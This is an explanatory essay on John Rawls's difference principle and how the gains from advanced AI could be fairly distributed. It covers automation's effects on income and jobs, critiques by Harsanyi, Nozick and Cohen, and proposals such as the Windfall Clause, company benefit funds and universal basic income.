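# The difference principle and the fair distribution of gains from advanced AI

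## What does the difference principle require, and does it apply to AI?

The difference principle, which the American philosopher John Rawls proposed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is a rule for judging economic inequality. It allows some people to have more than others only if the arrangement that gives them more also does as much as possible for the people who have least. Advanced AI gives the rule a new use. If machines take over paid work, income moves from wages to the owners of the machines, and a society has to decide how much of it the owners may keep.

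Rawls thought of society as a cooperative venture. People share an interest in cooperating because they produce more together than they could alone. But they disagree about how to divide what they produce, because each would rather have a larger share. Principles of justice are meant to settle this disagreement.

### Two principles in a fixed order

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives the final wording of Rawls's two principles. Under the first, every citizen has the same claim to a full set of basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and speech, the vote, and the protections of the rule of law. The second allows social and economic inequalities on two conditions. They must attach to positions open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity, and they must satisfy the difference principle, which requires them to be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

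Liberty outranks opportunity, and opportunity outranks the difference principle. Philosophers call this order lexical because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters tie. So a government may not exempt college students from a military draft on the ground that educated civilians speed up growth, even if the growth would help the poor. Nor could it enrich the poorest with a policy that let a few AI owners buy elections, because Rawls wanted equally able and motivated citizens to have similar chances of influencing politics, however rich or poor they are. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) applies the ranking to AI, arguing that efficiency cannot justify practices that undermine basic rights. For the same reason, *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) objects to taking the difference principle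 out of Rawls's theory and building it into an algorithm by itself.

Fair equality of opportunity requires, beyond a ban on discrimination, that people with equal talent and equal willingness to use it have equal prospects, whatever their class of origin. If talent and willingness are spread evenly across classes, about a quarter of the people in any broad occupation should come from the poorest quarter of families, and about a quarter from the richest.

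Rawls measured advantage by primary goods, the all-purpose means that he assumed every citizen needs: basic rights, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, the powers of office, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. The least advantaged are the group with the lowest expectations of these goods over a lifetime, such as unskilled laborers in one of his examples, rather than the single worst-off person. Someone can have more money and less self-respect than a neighbor, so the measure needs a rule for weighing one good against another (the index problem). The example below avoids this problem by using income alone.

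### Four policies

Suppose a society has two groups of equal size and can choose among four policies. The figures are average lifetime incomes, in thousands of dollars a year.

| Policy | Worse-off group | Better-off group | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25/25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 20/200 | 20 | 200 | 220 |
| 40/120 | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| 35/110 | 35 | 110 | 145 |

Someone who wants strict equality would pick 25/25, and someone who wants the largest total would pick 20/200. The difference principle requires 40/120, because the worse-off get more than under any other option. Rawls had no objection to the better-off earning three times as much, provided the gap benefits the worse-off, for instance by covering the cost of training or drawing people into jobs that are in demand.

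With more groups, the principle can go against a majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an economy that pays three groups 30,000, 90,000 and 150,000 with one that pays them 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000. Two of the three groups would prefer the second economy, but the difference principle selects the first.

Rawls's readers disagree about whether a society may justly stay at 35/110. Moving to 40/120 would help both groups, so on a strict reading justice requires the move. The philosopher Samuel Freeman (2024) disagrees in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana, on Rawlsian Contractualism*. On his reading, a society could stop at 35/110, for example to limit pollution, without wronging anyone, as long as no feasible arrangement would give the worse-off more while leaving the better-off at 110. Rawls himself called such points "just throughout", though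 not the best. On both readings, 20/200 is unjust, because cutting the better-off from 200 to 120 would double the income of the worse-off. Rawls called this kind of inequality unjust.

Now suppose the country starts at 20/200, and an AI boom lifts the worse-off from 20 to 21 and the better-off by a great deal. Although everyone gains, the boom still fails the test if another feasible policy would have lifted the worse-off to 40, because the difference principle compares an arrangement with its alternatives rather than with the past. A test that requires only that no one lose ground accepts whatever inequality it starts from. Freeman's opponents, Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana, make this objection to a "not worsening" standard in private law.

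Whether the boom satisfies the principle depends on what counts as "feasible". If taxes heavy enough to reach 40 would also have stopped the boom, then 40 was not feasible. Freeman adds that in an economy already far from just, the principle can require only what is realistically possible, along with gradual reform. Someone could therefore defend the boom by showing that 40 is out of reach, but showing only that 21 is more than 20 would not be enough.

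### Why choose the worst-off?

Rawls's official argument is a thought experiment, the original position. Representatives of the citizens make a final choice of principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about economics and psychology, and that everyone wants more primary goods. Because they do not know the class, race, sex, talents or religion of the person they represent, they cannot rig the principles in their own favor.

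Part of the argument uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Rawls did not think this a good rule in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought it reasonable when three conditions hold: the choosers have little basis for estimating probabilities, they can live with the outcome the rule guarantees, and the other options include outcomes they could not accept. Freedom of worship is the kind of case he had in mind. Someone who may turn out to belong to a small, unpopular faith should not risk that freedom for a higher average level of welfare.

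The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s and reached a different answer, which he defended against Rawls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He gave the chooser an equal chance, 1/n, of becoming any of the n members of society. A rational chooser then maximizes expected utility, (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n, which is the society's average utility. In the two-group example, if utility were proportional to income, the chooser would prefer 20/200, which averages 110, to 40/120, which averages 80.

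But an extra thousand dollars usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Suppose utility is logarithmic, so that every doubling of income adds the same amount. The policy with the higher product of the two incomes then has the higher average utility, so 40/120 (4,800) beats 20/200 (4,000). The two theories can therefore recommend the same policy, and Harsanyi expected them to agree in most situations. At 20/240 the products tie, and if the top income is any higher, maximizing average utility means leaving the worse-off at 20. The theories would therefore disagree if an AI boom raised top incomes enough.

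Harsanyi thought maximin was plainly irrational. A New Yorker who followed it would have to turn down a wonderful job in Chicago for a dreary one at home, because the plane to Chicago might crash. He thought the difference principle was no better as a moral rule. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic to treat only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi argued that the principle requires the doctor to treat the patient with cancer.

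Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, answered that a standard of fairness and a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things", and that his standard was never meant for a doctor choosing between two patients. Harsanyi called this answer inept. He argued that a whole country also has to decide whether its hospitals should favor the patients who would benefit most or the sickest patients, and asked at what number of people the principles of morality are supposed to change.

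Harsanyi was partly right. Rawls's distinction depends on what kind of thing is being judged, not on how many people are involved. His principles are for institutions that impose their rules on people who cannot realistically leave. They also rank groups by lifetime prospects, and Rawls assumed at first that every citizen can cooperate over a complete life, leaving serious illness for later. The difference principle therefore does not cover the dying patient, but it also offers little guidance for a national health budget, which Harsanyi was right to ask about.

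Rawls gave a more important reply later, in *Justice as Fairness* (2001), where he split the argument in two. The first part uses maximin to defend liberty and opportunity against the principle of average utility alone. The second part addresses a stronger rival, which guarantees the liberties, the opportunities and a minimum income, and otherwise maximizes average utility. Rawls did not use maximin against this rival. He conceded that an appeal to people's dislike of uncertainty would be "a very weak argument", and relied instead on reciprocity and on what citizens could openly accept from one another.

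The four policies show what he meant. If the floor is 20 and utility rises in proportion to income, the rival principle requires people at 20 to accept half of what they could have had so that others can have 200. The difference principle requires people at 120 to forgo a further 80 so that others can have 40 instead of 20. Rawls thought the second sacrifice much easier to ask of someone, since those who make it remain well ahead. Harsanyi thought the difference principle was the unfair one, because its absolute priority for the worst-off lets a tiny gain at the bottom outweigh any loss elsewhere. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces the disagreement to different moral ideals rather than to a mistake in decision theory by either side. That seems correct, because the difference principle expresses a view of what people who cooperate as equals owe each other, and no theorem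 about rational choice forces someone who rejects that view to accept it.

### Institutions, firms and AI systems

Rawls applied his principles to the "basic structure" of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions taken together. This includes the constitution, property law, the organization of the economy, and the family. People are born into these institutions, the state enforces their rules, and they shape what people want as well as what they get. If the rules are just, citizens and companies may pursue their own ends within them.

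The difference principle therefore should not be applied to a single firm or product. If a company sells a program that can do the work of ten thousand insurance clerks, whether the clerks end up worse off over their lives depends on unemployment insurance, retraining, the tax on the company's profits and who owns its shares. The company controls very little of that, and the same program could exist in a just economy or an unjust one. Freeman makes a parallel point about law, arguing that the principle applies to systems of rules, not to one regulation at a time. Rawls did not want courts to enforce the principle, because nobody can tell exactly whether an economy satisfies it without fully understanding how that economy works. It may often be clear, however, that an economy does not satisfy it.

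This restriction has a drawback. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) notes that some of Rawls's contemporaries faulted him for overlooking unethical conduct by individuals. Researchers who use his principles to judge an algorithm face the same problem.

Iason Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, nonetheless thinks that Rawls's principles of justice now apply to AI. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he claims that the basic structure of society consists of people and technology working together, and that AI increasingly shapes how its parts operate. Algorithms help decide who gets bail, a loan, public housing or welfare. Gabriel argues that these systems meet two of Rawls's grounds for applying principles of justice to a practice. The first is background justice. Without correction, many separate transactions can add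 up to inequalities that leave some people at the mercy of others, and algorithms now mediate much of that process. The second is how deeply the practice affects a person's life chances.

Gabriel concludes that when an AI system becomes part of a key social practice, we should ask whether it "does the most it possibly can do" for the worst-off, compared with other possible designs. He thinks taxing the winners afterward would not be enough, because some chances to prevent inequality exist only at the design stage, and because a cash transfer does not restore self-respect lost to a demeaning system.

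One objection is that deep influence does not make something part of the basic structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of religion, which shapes lives profoundly but which Rawls left out because societies can cooperate without it. The same is true of AI. Gabriel's defender can answer that societies do need courts and credit to cooperate, and that AI is now part of how these work. But then the principles apply to the courts and the credit system, and it no longer follows that each model used in them must pass the test separately. A lending model with mediocre results for poor borrowers might be acceptable if taxes and public banks make up the difference. Gabriel also speaks of the least advantaged member "of that system", but the worst-placed mortgage applicant may be nowhere near the bottom of society. These objections weaken his general test more than his point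 about self-respect.

Scholars also disagree about whether private companies belong to the basic structure. Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, reports that some confine it to institutions with legal power to coerce, which excludes corporations, while others include anything with profound effects. She finds Rawls's statements partly contradictory, and she includes every organization that provides or deploys AI. Gabriel is more cautious, noting that Rawls kept the media outside the basic structure and calling the case for extending the principles to a wider set of AI systems "somewhat inconclusive".

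The difference principle applies to the division of the gains from AI on any of these readings, because they all include property law, taxation and the organization of the economy in the basic structure. These institutions determine who receives the income that AI produces.

Rawls did not count ownership of natural resources and means of production among the basic liberties, so the difference principle governs it. This includes ownership of data centers, chips and shares in an AI company, though owners might object that their property is itself a basic liberty and so ranks above the difference principle. Freeman explains that the first principle does protect personal property, such as a home, because people need it for their independence and self-respect. Robert Nozick, Rawls's best-known libertarian critic, rejected Rawls's whole approach because, in Westerstrand's summary, he held that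 people are entitled to whatever they have acquired or received justly. Readers who agree with Nozick will not accept that the rules of ownership can be revised to benefit the worst-off. Rawls allows such revision within limits set by the higher-ranking principles. A state may tax a data center's income heavily if that does the most for the worst-off, but it may not conscript engineers to run the data center, because free choice of occupation ranks above the difference principle.

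## Would an economy automated by AI be unjust by Rawls's standards?

Rawls's principles do not condemn automation as such. The answer depends partly on what automation would do to incomes, and economists disagree about that.

### How automation moves income

Workers and capital (everything else used in production, such as machines, buildings and software) have usually needed each other. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so as owners accumulate capital, each extra unit earns less and the workers who use it become more valuable. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say they think this explains why capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between about 20 and 40 percent. They expect that share to rise toward 100 percent once AI and robots can do all the work, because extra machines would then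 stay useful without extra workers.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a number, ω, to measure how easily AI can replace human thinking. In a simple version of their model, which gives human and AI work the same weight, the human share of the income from cognitive work is H^ω / (H^ω + A^ω), where H is the amount of cognitive work done by humans and A the amount done by AI. If A grows to a hundred times H, humans receive 99 percent of that income when ω is −1 and the machines still need people to direct them, but only 9 percent when ω is ½ and the machines can work without them. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, questions whether labor's share would really fall to zero and notes that such scenarios combine many assumptions, including how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out.

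Some workers could also lose to other workers. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide the labor force into people whom AI can replace, people who build AI, and people who do neither. In one of their illustrations, the three groups are equally large and start with equal pay. If AI then becomes four times as productive as it was when firms first found it worth using, their formulas give these results:

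| Group | Examples | Pay before | Pay after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable by AI | Customer service, routine coding | 100 | 46 |
| Neither | Doctors, teachers | 100 | 116 |
| Builders of AI | Machine learning engineers | 100 | 186 |

Total output rises by 16 percent, but the workers AI can replace lose more than half their pay, because employers won't pay a person more than the price of an AI that does the same job. The gains go to engineers rather than shareholders because firms in this version compete until they make no profit. With a monopoly, the owner would take part of the gains, but AI would spread more slowly and the replaceable workers would lose less.

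If the income does go to capital, most people own too little of it to benefit much. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded stock. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent held no stock in 2022. The richest tenth own 93 percent of all stock, according to Noema's *Extreme Inequality Presages The Revolt Against It*. Real estate, usually a home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half and contributes nothing to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95 after full automation. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

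### The evidence on jobs so far

Nothing on this scale has happened yet. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

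Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or control for remote work, but it shrinks when they control for education. Some of the trends also began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

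*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) came closer to testing the cause, because its data identify which employers had adopted chatbots. The study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, linked their answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but the firms that had adopted chatbots were not responsible for the fall.

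The Danish records stop in December 2024, eighteen months before the American ones, so they don't cover the effects of more capable systems released later. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (November 2026) reviews the conflicting studies and concludes that the size and cause of the effect on junior workers are still unresolved. This evidence gives some reason to worry about first jobs, but the rest of the case against an automated economy concerns what might happen later.

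### Political influence and fair opportunity

Rawls ranked political liberty first and held that it must have "fair value", meaning that rich and poor should have a similar chance of influencing politics. Under welfare-state capitalism, a few people own most of the capital and the state pays benefits to the rest. According to the political philosopher Martin O'Neill, one of the faults Rawls found in this system was that control of the economy, and of much of political life, "rests in few hands".

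Automation could concentrate wealth in fewer hands. Owners would have more money to spend on politics, and workers would lose the power to strike. Trammell and Patel discuss a theory that democracy spread because industrialization gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could organize. If the theory is right, AI could reverse the process, and a ruling group with a robotic army might not need popular support. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive anyway, because power can also come from the ability to do damage, which may remain widespread. But even if that ability preserved elections, it would not be enough to meet Rawls's requirement, because a poor candidate could still have far less chance of winning than an equally able rich one.

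A defender of large fortunes could propose public funding for campaigns and strict limits on political donations. If these measures worked, the fortunes would pass this test. Some socialist readers of Rawls think relying on them is too risky and conclude that large-scale means of production should belong to the public. Their worry is reasonable, since people who own most of the economy have the motive and the means to weaken the limits. Whether an automated economy fails the test therefore depends on how well its political system is protected from the influence of wealth, and higher benefits for the poor would not make up for a failure.

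A shortage of entry-level jobs does not automatically violate fair equality of opportunity, because the principle compares equally talented people from different classes. If firms cut junior hiring equally for the children of rich and poor families, a generation would lose out but neither class would fall behind the other. The shortage would violate the principle if the remaining jobs went to people whose parents could make introductions or support them through unpaid internships. That is plausible, but the Stanford comparisons do not show it because they are by age and occupation, not parents' income. There is also some evidence that AI can help people get into new occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, especially to IT support and office jobs that require no formal credentials. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those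 who moved than for other employed workers.

Inheritance could do more harm to fair opportunity than a shortage of junior jobs. At present, a talented person from a poor family can become rich by working or founding a company. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to close that route, because machines would do the entrepreneurs' work too. Children's wealth would then depend on how much their parents had and how much of it they passed on. Fair equality of opportunity is about positions rather than wealth, and a fully automated economy might have few positions left. But people would still hold political office, sit on boards and run foundations, and heirs would have a head start in all three.

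Under Rawls's theory, cash payments cannot make up for a lack of fair opportunity. Suppose a country paid $60,000 a year to everyone automation had shut out of law and medicine, and let shareholders' children take the few remaining training places. Even if the poorest people were richer than ever before, Rawls would call the arrangement unjust, because fair opportunity takes priority over the difference principle.

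### Automation and the worst-off

If the automated economy did keep political influence and opportunity fair, it could have very rich owners and still satisfy the difference principle. Defenders of the owners' wealth would have to show that automation produces gains that were not otherwise possible, that those gains make up for what displaced workers lose, and that no feasible policy could pass more of the gains to the worst-off. The last might be true if, for example, higher taxes would stop the investment that produces the gains. The philosopher Tom Parr considered this defense in 2022 and found it unconvincing in many cases, but he thought critics had to say where it goes wrong.

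An automated economy is most likely to be unjust on the last point. In Jackson and Kanik's example, a tax on the builders of AI could raise the replaceable workers' income from 46 back to 100 and leave everyone at least as well off as before. But the difference principle requires more than that, as the four-policy example showed. Jackson and Kanik assume that people work the same amount whatever the tax, so a government could pay all three groups 116 without reducing output, and the principle would require it to do so.

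Real taxes discourage some work, so the achievable figure would be lower. Trammell and Patel think this problem would largely disappear under full automation, because the economy would no longer need to reward hard work or entrepreneurship. Two other problems would get worse, because growth would depend more on saving, which taxes on capital discourage, and robot factories could move to whichever country taxed them least. An owner of capital who argued that the poor could not have more would then be relying mostly on governments' failure to cooperate on tax.

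Parr mainly objects to the difference principle itself, which he thinks often doesn't settle what a government should do about displaced workers. Suppose a government can afford either more retraining or higher unemployment benefits. Retraining gives people access to one primary good, positions of authority and responsibility, while benefits give them another, income. The choice is easy if retraining would get most people back to work and the alternative is a tiny increase in benefits. It is usually harder, and more data would not settle it, because of the index problem of how to weigh primary goods against each other. Automation makes this problem especially troublesome because losing a job affects several primary goods at once. Retraining also doesn't help everyone. In Jackson and Kanik's model, it moves people into the better-paid group but leaves the pay gap between the groups unchanged,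 so people who cannot retrain are as far behind as before.

Defenders of Rawls cannot avoid the problem of weighing different goods by counting only income. O'Neill (2008) points out that paying people afterward does not change who has authority at work, and he thinks it tends to undermine their self-respect. Parr reports that O'Neill would let legislatures decide through democratic deliberation how to weigh these goods.

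Parr first responds that a vote can make a policy legitimate without making it just. He then tries to improve O'Neill's idea. Two policies may be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal, since adding a dollar to one would not make it better than the other. By voting for one of them, a society could commit itself to that policy and gain a reason to stick with it, much as someone who has taken up the piano has a reason to practice it rather than the violin.

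But voters can be wrong about the options. Parr imagines a population that unanimously votes for slightly higher wages because everyone has overlooked decisive reasons to prefer much more free time. He doubts that such a mistake could determine what justice requires. A defender of the democratic solution could say that governments should follow the choice people would have made without the mistake, but Parr thinks this moves away from the difference principle and toward his own proposal.

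That proposal comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who asked what insurance people would buy in a fair market. Everyone would have the same amount to spend and the same policies to choose from. They would know what each policy costs and does, and the average risk of losing their job to a machine, but not their own risk. Governments should then provide at least what people would typically have bought. Parr expects most people to insure their income. He also expects them to pay for retraining and for economic policies that create jobs, because they value work for the skills, company and social standing it brings as well as for the income.

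Parr does not expect them to choose a tax on automation. Although the tax would make displacement less likely, everyone would give up some of the benefits of cheaper production and easier work. He makes an exception if automation becomes far faster than it was when he was writing. The payroll data show no economy-wide displacement, which suggests that the exception does not apply yet.

Insurance gives clearer guidance on the choice between retraining and benefits, at least while there are jobs to retrain for. In a fully automated economy, retraining could not lead to a new job, so the policy would have to pay out mainly in cash. The index problem matters less for judging an economy than for choosing a remedy. If the worst-off have less income, less authority and less support for their self-respect than they would under a feasible alternative, the economy fails the difference principle however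 these goods are weighed.

### Two objections about great fortunes

Suppose a hundred million people each choose to pay an AI company $20 a month, and its founder becomes enormously rich. Robert Nozick would consider this outcome just, even if the worst-off could have had more, provided that the customers came by their money justly and nobody used force or fraud. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who rejected this view, wrote in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991) that its supporters usually argue that rich people produced part of their wealth themselves and received the rest voluntarily from others who were entitled to it.

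Rawls can agree that the founder is entitled to whatever she was promised under the rules. But her fortune depends on rules about patents, corporations and taxes, and his principles are meant for judging those rules. Automation also weakens part of the case that Cohen describes, because an heir who lives on dividends from self-running factories has produced nothing. His claim depends entirely on how the wealth reached him. Nozick could still accept that claim, because a bequest is a voluntary transfer.

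Cohen attacked Rawls from the left. His example was the British government's 1988 decision to cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent. Supporters could argue that talented people would produce more at the lower rate and that the poor would benefit as a result. Cohen accepted the difference principle and did not dispute these factual claims. He asked why the poor could not have the same benefits at the higher rate. The only reason, he argued, is that the talented would choose to produce less and "in effect, go on strike". If they believed in the difference principle themselves, they would not need the extra money as an incentive to produce more.

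Cohen likened people who hold out for high pay to kidnappers. *Justice for we but not for me* (2009) explains that paying a ransom is often prudent, but the kidnapper cannot claim that justice requires it. An AI founder who refuses to work for less than $50 billion is in a similar position if she could happily do the same work for $50 million. The poor may need her to be that rich, but only because she has made it a condition of working. Cohen did not object to extra pay for particularly unpleasant work.

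Rawlsians usually reply that the difference principle applies to institutions, not to people's reasons for taking a job. This does not fully answer Cohen, who was asking whether the founder's demand is justified, not whether the state should force her to drop it. But it does limit what his objection implies for policy. A government has to set taxes based on how founders will actually behave, and if higher taxes would make them stop working, the poor could end up with less.

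Cohen's argument is also about pay for talent. He deliberately left aside the case for high returns on investment, but AI fortunes consist mostly of shares. Still, he suspected that inequalities in general look necessary only when people take earlier choices and existing inequalities for granted, and an investor's threat to move a data center abroad is also a choice. If Trammell and Patel are right that machines will eventually do the founders' work, society will no longer need to pay for founders' talent, and defenders of great fortunes will have to rely on the case for high returns on investment.

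## Which ways of sharing the gains would meet the principle?

A country could pay everyone a cash income, make everyone a part-owner of the machines, or rely on AI companies to give away part of their profits. To satisfy the difference principle, a policy must do as much as is feasible for the least advantaged while respecting the liberties and opportunities that Rawls ranked above the principle.

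### Pledges by AI companies

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. Companies would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits. The contributions would work like an income tax, with brackets based on a firm's annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

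| Part of the firm's profit | Share the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of gross world product | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of the profit. Divided among ten billion people, that would be about $49 each per year.

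At least one large AI developer already earns enough to reach the second bracket. The world economy produced about $117 trillion in 2025, which put the 0.1 percent line at about $117 billion, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $132 billion after tax that year. A signatory with that profit would owe 1 percent of the $15 billion above the line, or $150 million. Alphabet's bill would be somewhat higher, because *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the proposal, counts profits before income tax. It reserves "windfall" for profits of roughly 1 percent of gross world product or more, now over $1 trillion a year. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is far below even the 0.1 percent line. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion.

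The distant trigger helps make the pledge legal. American directors must act in their corporation's interest, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts would judge a pledge by its expected cost when the company signed it. If a company had a 1 percent chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and owed the same amount every year afterward, the pledge would cost it about $649 million in present value. That is about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

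A company might also sign a windfall clause to protect itself. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which firms can develop AI faster by taking fewer precautions, and a careless winner may cause a disaster that leaves every firm with nothing. The chance of avoiding disaster is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Δ is the leading firm's advantage over the runner-up, and e is how bad it is to lose to a rival, as a fraction of how bad a disaster would be. If Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.8, the chance of avoiding disaster is 25 percent.

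Suppose every firm pledges half of the prize to charity, and the firms regard money going to those charities as 0.2 times as bad as a disaster. Losing then matters less, because the winner keeps less and the losers value some of what the charities do. By the model's formulas, e falls to about 0.44 and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 45 percent. Both the winner and the losers can expect to do better than before. The pledge would take effect only if every competitor signed, so no firm would have to give money away while its rivals kept theirs.

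But the model gives no reason to expect the money to reach the worst-off. A firm gains more from the pledge when it likes the recipients more, so it might prefer a fund for its favorite scientific research to one for displaced clerks.

Enforcement is another weakness. A company could use accounting tricks or contractual loopholes to shrink its reported profit, and one that earned several percent of world output might be powerful enough to obstruct a lawsuit. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting could close some loopholes, but they concede the clause probably could not stop a company from deliberately breaking its promise.

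Even if every company kept its promise, the clause would not be a rule of the basic structure. Property and tax law would still assign the profit to shareholders, who would return part of it on terms they had accepted, and a company that never signed would owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but argue that companies can adopt the clause now, without waiting for a political majority. That is a good reason to sign, but it does not show that the clause satisfies the difference principle. A flat 20 percent tax on the same $5 trillion would raise $1 trillion, about twice as much as the clause. If such a tax is feasible and would not reduce the profit much, the worst-off could receive more from it than from the clause.

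In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The fund has since received 846,840,960 shares, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a Japanese summary of the company's final prospectus. At $83 each, the price of Anthropic's public offering in November (Anthropic, 2026), they were worth about $70.3 billion.

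If the share price stays 50 percent above the offering price for long enough, the board may choose to add up to 2 percent of the company's stock to the fund, and it may choose to do so again after each further rise of 50 percent. The board also decides how to spend the money until it approves separate rules for the fund. Four managers, three of them Anthropic co-founders, then take over. Anthropic mentions large donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups and help for workers whom AI displaces, but it has not named recipients. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

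The company's founders have separately pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that this pledge is worth $112 billion, but the founders can withdraw it, and its value depends on the share price.

Unlike the Windfall Clause, the fund already holds assets. But its $70.3 billion would cover a one-time payment of only about $200 per American, or about $2,000 each if all of it went to the poorest tenth. The poorest have no right to any of it, since the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary and its managers may choose other causes. A universal basic income (UBI) set by law could give them that right, which is its main advantage over a pledge.

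### Cash for everyone

How well a UBI helps the worst-off depends on both the payment and the tax that funds it. Rich people receive the payment too, but someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax is no better off than before. Growiec and colleagues similarly point out that paying everyone the same amount leaves the dollar gaps between people unchanged, and only the tax that funds the payment can narrow them.

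The philosophical dispute is about people who could work but choose not to. In 1974 the economist Richard Musgrave pointed out that if only income and wealth count, someone who could earn a good living but prefers leisure will appear to be among the worst-off, and others will have to support him. Rawls replied in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988) that leisure could count as a primary good. If the standard working day is eight hours, a person who surfs off Malibu all day has eight more hours of leisure than a worker. Rawls suggested treating those extra hours as equal in value to the primary goods of the least advantaged. The surfer would then be no worse off than the least advantaged and would have no claim to public money.

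Freeman likewise reads the difference principle as covering people who do their fair share. A laid-off clerk who is looking for a job meets this condition because she is willing to work.

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs defended the surfers in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991). He imagined two people, Crazy and Lazy, with equal plots of land. Crazy wants to work all day and could use more land, while Lazy needs only part of his. If Crazy rents the rest, Lazy has an income without working, but he is living on his share of the land rather than on Crazy's effort. Van Parijs argued that inherited wealth and technology are like the land, because nobody now alive did anything to deserve them. He added that good jobs are scarce assets too, so someone who gives up his claim to one may ask those who hold them for compensation.

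The weak point in this argument is the comparison with land. Unlike land, a data center exists because people designed, paid for and built it. Someone who takes a share of its earnings while refusing to help is benefiting from other people's contributions, which violates Rawls's idea of reciprocity. This objection weakens as automation advances, because if machines build the next generation of machines and heirs own them, the owners have contributed no more than the surfer has.

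Rawls's own method leads to a similar result. If the standard working day fell to one hour, the surfer would have only one more hour of leisure than everyone else, and it would be hard to argue that this hour was worth as much as a worker's whole bundle of primary goods. If nobody had to work, the surfer would have no extra leisure at all. Freeman's condition would also exclude almost nobody, because everyone's fair share of work would then be zero.

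The difficult period comes before that, when machines do most jobs but hospitals still need nurses. A UBI would then pay people who turned down work that others had to do. In 1996, the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a "participation income" for people who work, study, look for a job, care for someone or volunteer. This keeps Rawls's condition and recognizes contributions that the market doesn't pay for. But officials would have to check how people spend their time, which is intrusive and might exclude some of the people most in need.

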